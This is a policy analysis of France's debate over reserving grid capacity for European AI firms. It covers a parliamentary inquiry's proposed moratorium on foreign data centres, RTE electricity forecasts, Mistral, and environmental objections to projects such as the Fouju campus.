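Five presidential candidates debated AI on the news channel BFMTV on 4 December. *Quelle IA souveraine veulent les candidats à la présidentielle ?* (Loupia, 2026) reported the next day that all five wanted France to use "sovereign" AI but disagreed about taxing the technology and about European digital rules. The disagreement over European rules matters for a reservation because France cannot lawfully favour European-owned firms in its grid queue unless the EU changes the law.

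### The inquiry's moratorium

The inquiry committee adopted Chatelain's report behind closed doors on 8 July and published it on 15 July. It contains 18 recommendations and 29 proposals, according to Theatrum Belli's *Dépendances numériques*. In the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 47* (2026), Chatelain tells her colleagues that the recommendations are fairly consensual measures the State could take soon, while the proposals deal with more structural questions.

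The moratorium is proposal 21. Press accounts such as Musset (2026), in *Cloud*, placed it among the 18 recommendations, which makes it look more widely agreed than it was. The record of the July meeting lists six deputies as present, and none of the others commented on the moratorium after Chatelain presented it. They mostly discussed open-source software, public aid and business secrets. The trade publication Batiactu's *Un moratoire sur les data centers étrangers préconisé par les députés* (2026) describes tighter rules for foreign data centres as a cross-party cause. That seems right about the general aim, but it doesn't show that a majority would vote for a moratorium.

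Musset also describes the moratorium as aimed especially at the American cloud giants, and it goes much further. Chatelain would stop projects whose developers are non-European companies, investment funds or property companies, as well as any project not intended for European users. Her wording, applied to the grid capacity that developers had reserved by spring 2026, gives this result:

| Developer | Reserved, MW | Would the moratorium apply? |
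|---|---|---|
| Property and logistics companies | 6,420 | Yes, whatever their nationality |
| Specialists from outside the EU | 2,484 | Yes |
| Hyperscalers | 1,980 | Yes |
| International investors | 755 | Yes |
| French energy companies | 1,899 | Only if the users are not European |
| French and other EU specialists | 1,384 | Only if the users are not European |

At least 11.6 GW of the 14.9 GW (78%) would stop. French and other EU property companies and investors own about 3.8 GW of that.

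Chatelain gives several reasons for such a broad halt. She thinks speculation drives much of the building, and that foreign companies will take most of the computing even where the developer is French. France's digital services tax also doesn't cover cloud computing, so the State cannot be sure of much revenue. She says the authorities sped up construction before anyone had examined whether the policy made sense. Her evidence on speculation is weaker than she suggests. She attributes more than 60% of the planned capacity to property companies and investment funds, but their share in her published figures is 48%. The rest of the 60% belongs to French energy companies.

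Her argument does not rely on a shortage of electricity. In her report, she equates the reserved 15 GW to 24% of the capacity of France's nuclear fleet. That figure is a poor guide to how much power the sites will use, because large data centres have so far drawn only a fraction of their connection capacity.

RTE told the inquiry that France can supply data centres as well as the transport, heating and industry that will switch to electricity. It expects dedicated data-centre sites to use 21 to 32 TWh in 2035, up from about 4 TWh now, and perhaps 50 TWh by 2050. The growth to 2035 would take 18% to 30% of the 2025 surplus. Chatelain accepts this and says the physical problem is in a few crowded areas, including the Paris region and Lorraine, where factories and data centres need the same connections. Her case for the moratorium therefore depends on who benefits from the data centres and on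 their environmental effects.

Proposal 22 would then have the State control the building of AI data centres. The State could license projects according to their exposure to foreign law, their environmental effects and the variety of models and users they serve. It could grant concessions and charge a fee on the computing sold. Or it could set up an investment company with mostly public capital, which could borrow more cheaply than a private developer. Chatelain expects such control to let the State reserve computing for research and socially useful work.

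She also wants the State to hold a "golden share" in Mistral so that it could veto some changes of ownership and sales of strategic assets. Parliament would first have to amend the rules, which exclude companies created after 2017. Bpifrance would also have to raise its stake from 2% to 5%, which would cost about €630 million at the valuation of September's funding round. Mensch's proposal lacks such a safeguard, and if France reserved power for Mistral because it is European, the government would want some assurance that the company will stay European.

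### Why a moratorium is not a reservation

A moratorium would stop construction but, unlike a reservation, would not determine who gets capacity. If France halted 78% of the planned projects, Mistral would not gain a grid connection, a site or a customer, and EDF would keep exporting its surplus electricity.

A pause could still help Mensch with timing by slowing down his richer competitors. But developers hold their grid capacity by contract, so if the government froze building permits and left those contracts in place, nobody else could use the connections either. Chatelain asks the State to find a quick way to carry out the moratorium, but does not say what would happen to capacity that developers have already reserved.

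It would also stop projects that Mistral is counting on, including the campus at Fouju, which MGX controls. A French property company that wanted to build a data centre for Mistral alone would have to wait too. Mensch and Chatelain agree about where the money goes, but Mensch wants France to build faster, with foreign capital where necessary, while Chatelain wants to slow down until the State has decided what the country needs.

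### The case for openness

Guillaume Basset, deputy chief executive of Business France, the agency that promotes investment in the country, told The Next Web that the chance will not come again. He said foreign companies tend to concentrate their investment in a single country, so France could lose an investor's later projects along with the first one.

This argument is persuasive about SoftBank, which could take its plans elsewhere, but less so about the queue as a whole. RTE already assumes that developers will abandon about 40% of their projects, and other companies are waiting for the connections. However, the investors that a strict rule turned away would include those with the most money, who are the most likely to finish their projects. Basset's job is to attract foreign investment, so he has reason to stress the risk of losing it.

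EDF also has a financial interest in openness, because it has debts to pay and electricity to sell. If France refused a data centre, EDF could usually export the power instead, but it would lose the sale at times when it now turns reactors down for lack of demand. Chatelain concedes that selling more electricity also helps pay for the grid, provided data centres pay the full charges and do not make RTE spend even more on reinforcement.

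Supporters of foreign projects can also claim to be defending sovereignty. French authorities can inspect, tax and regulate a data centre near Lille, but not one in Texas. Chatelain partly agrees. She writes that having the machines on French soil is necessary for controlling the data but not sufficient, because American law can still apply to an American owner. For a French hospital that will buy an American service either way, a server in France is better than one abroad, though Mensch could reply that the hospital's money would still leave France.

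The government wants both foreign AI investment and digital sovereignty. Macron courted foreign investors with the slogan "Plug, baby, plug!", while Anne Le Hénanff, the AI minister, promised to make digital sovereignty her guiding principle. Roland Lescure, the economy minister, told the Senate in June that sovereignty would be an essential issue in the coming months and years. Ministers have not said how they would choose between a large foreign investor and a smaller European one that wanted the same grid connection.

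### Critics who reject both sides

Kloetzli, writing for the climate website Bon Pote, argues that "sovereignty" is now so vague that ministers use it to defend building data centres while the left uses it to defend a moratorium on them. She thinks even the moratorium has a difficulty, because someone would have to define a sovereign data centre in an industry whose suppliers depend on one another across borders.

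Julien Nocetti, an associate researcher at Ifri, gave her a more workable definition of sovereignty as control over the dependencies that a country considers most critical or least acceptable. He does not equate it with self-sufficiency, and he considers it unrealistic to nationalise all this infrastructure. By that standard, a reservation would be worth having if it removed a dependency that matters more than the ones it left. Mistral's data centres would still need American chips, but an American order to cut off a model, like the one in June, would not stop Mistral's own models from running.

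Jean-Marc Jancovici, an engineer who co-founded the Shift Project, argues in RTL's *Il n'y a pas de place pour développer l'IA* (2026) that electricity from the new reactors should not go to data centres. The piece was published days before Macron was due to confirm the reactors. Jancovici's objection applies to Mistral as much as to Microsoft. RTE expects enough low-carbon power for data centres and other users, though its forecast assumes that data centres fill up slowly.

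Other environmental objections are also unrelated to ownership. The cooling equipment planned at Fouju would contain 514 tonnes of a PFAS refrigerant, a type of chemical that persists in the environment. The regional environmental authority expects about 3% to leak each year, or 15 tonnes, and wants an assessment of the health risks. The campus's 613 diesel generators would produce roughly half as much power as EDF's entire fossil-fuel fleet in mainland France. Chatelain writes that they would exceed the fleet's capacity, but she compares the energy of the fuel going into the generators with the electricity coming out of EDF's plants. The generators may also have to run for longer than a brief test. A data centre at Les Ulis ran on its generators for 270 hours in November 2020.

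She also rejects the claim that clean French electricity justifies building the data centres. The French environment agency has warned that a large expansion of data centres would raise the sector's emissions beyond what the Paris climate agreement allows. Building in France rather than Texas reduces emissions only if the French site replaces the Texan one, and AI companies are building in both places. In September the French Senate published its own study, *L'empreinte environnementale de l'IA*, whose subtitle presents AI as both a challenge for the planet and an opportunity for France and Europe.

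La Lettre's *La fronde anti-data centers s'organise en France* (2026) reported in late September that associations and residents' groups opposed to data centres were trying to coordinate nationally against a better-organised industry lobby, with SoftBank's project as their symbolic target. On 3 September, Rahmoune's *Data centers* (2026) reported Lescure's statement that France was not immune to the kind of anger data centres have provoked in the United States. Poussart describes public anger over the land, water and electricity that data centres use. The opposition could help Mistral if it persuades the government to be more selective about foreign projects, but it could also delay Mistral's own sites, since a neighbour who objects to noise or lost farmland will not be reassured by a French owner.

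### What has been decided

The measure closest to a legal preference for European companies failed before Mensch's remarks at the G7 lunch became public. A law to simplify business rules allows large data centres to obtain status as projects of major national interest, which makes them easier to build. Philippe Latombe, the centrist deputy who chaired the inquiry, persuaded the National Assembly to limit that status to European companies, but a joint committee of deputies and senators removed the limit. Chatelain attributes the removal to a lobbying campaign by large technology companies.

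The clause would not have reserved any electricity, but it shows that a majority of deputies were willing to accept a nationality test. The test was dropped in negotiations with the Senate. At the July meeting, Latombe hoped that members would turn the inquiry's recommendations into amendments to later bills. No bill to reserve electricity for European AI firms, or to impose the moratorium, appears to have followed.

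The government has done more for Mistral as a customer. According to Chatelain, it plans to give a million public employees an AI assistant based on Mistral's models. The plan gives Mistral some of the demand it says it needs, without affecting anyone's access to the grid.

EDF has not announced any change in how it chooses developers. When it offered the Creys-Mépieu site in July, it again promised a non-discriminatory selection. The State also has little power to move particular data centres up the grid queue. Chatelain reports that prefects can rank industrial projects against one another in crowded areas, but cannot use this procedure to move a factory ahead of a data centre or the reverse. The procedure expires in spring 2027.

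In an interview with Politico on 1 December, Macron announced eight more reactors. He said cheap low-carbon power put France "in a very good position" in the AI race, according to RFI. Guyot (2026), in *Pour alimenter les géants de l'IA, Emmanuel Macron promet 8 nouveaux réacteurs*, describes the aim as attracting data centres and the investment that comes with them. Neither account of the interview mentions reserving a share of the power for European companies.

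The European Commission has not endorsed a reservation either, and its draft Cloud and AI Development Act points towards equal access. The US government and the hyperscalers do not appear to have responded publicly to Mensch's idea, but there has been no French text for them to oppose.

RTE's new grid queue rules should take effect in early 2027, shortly before the April presidential election. A new president who wanted a reservation would have to decide quickly whether to reopen those rules, while developers kept turning their reserved capacity into binding connection agreements.
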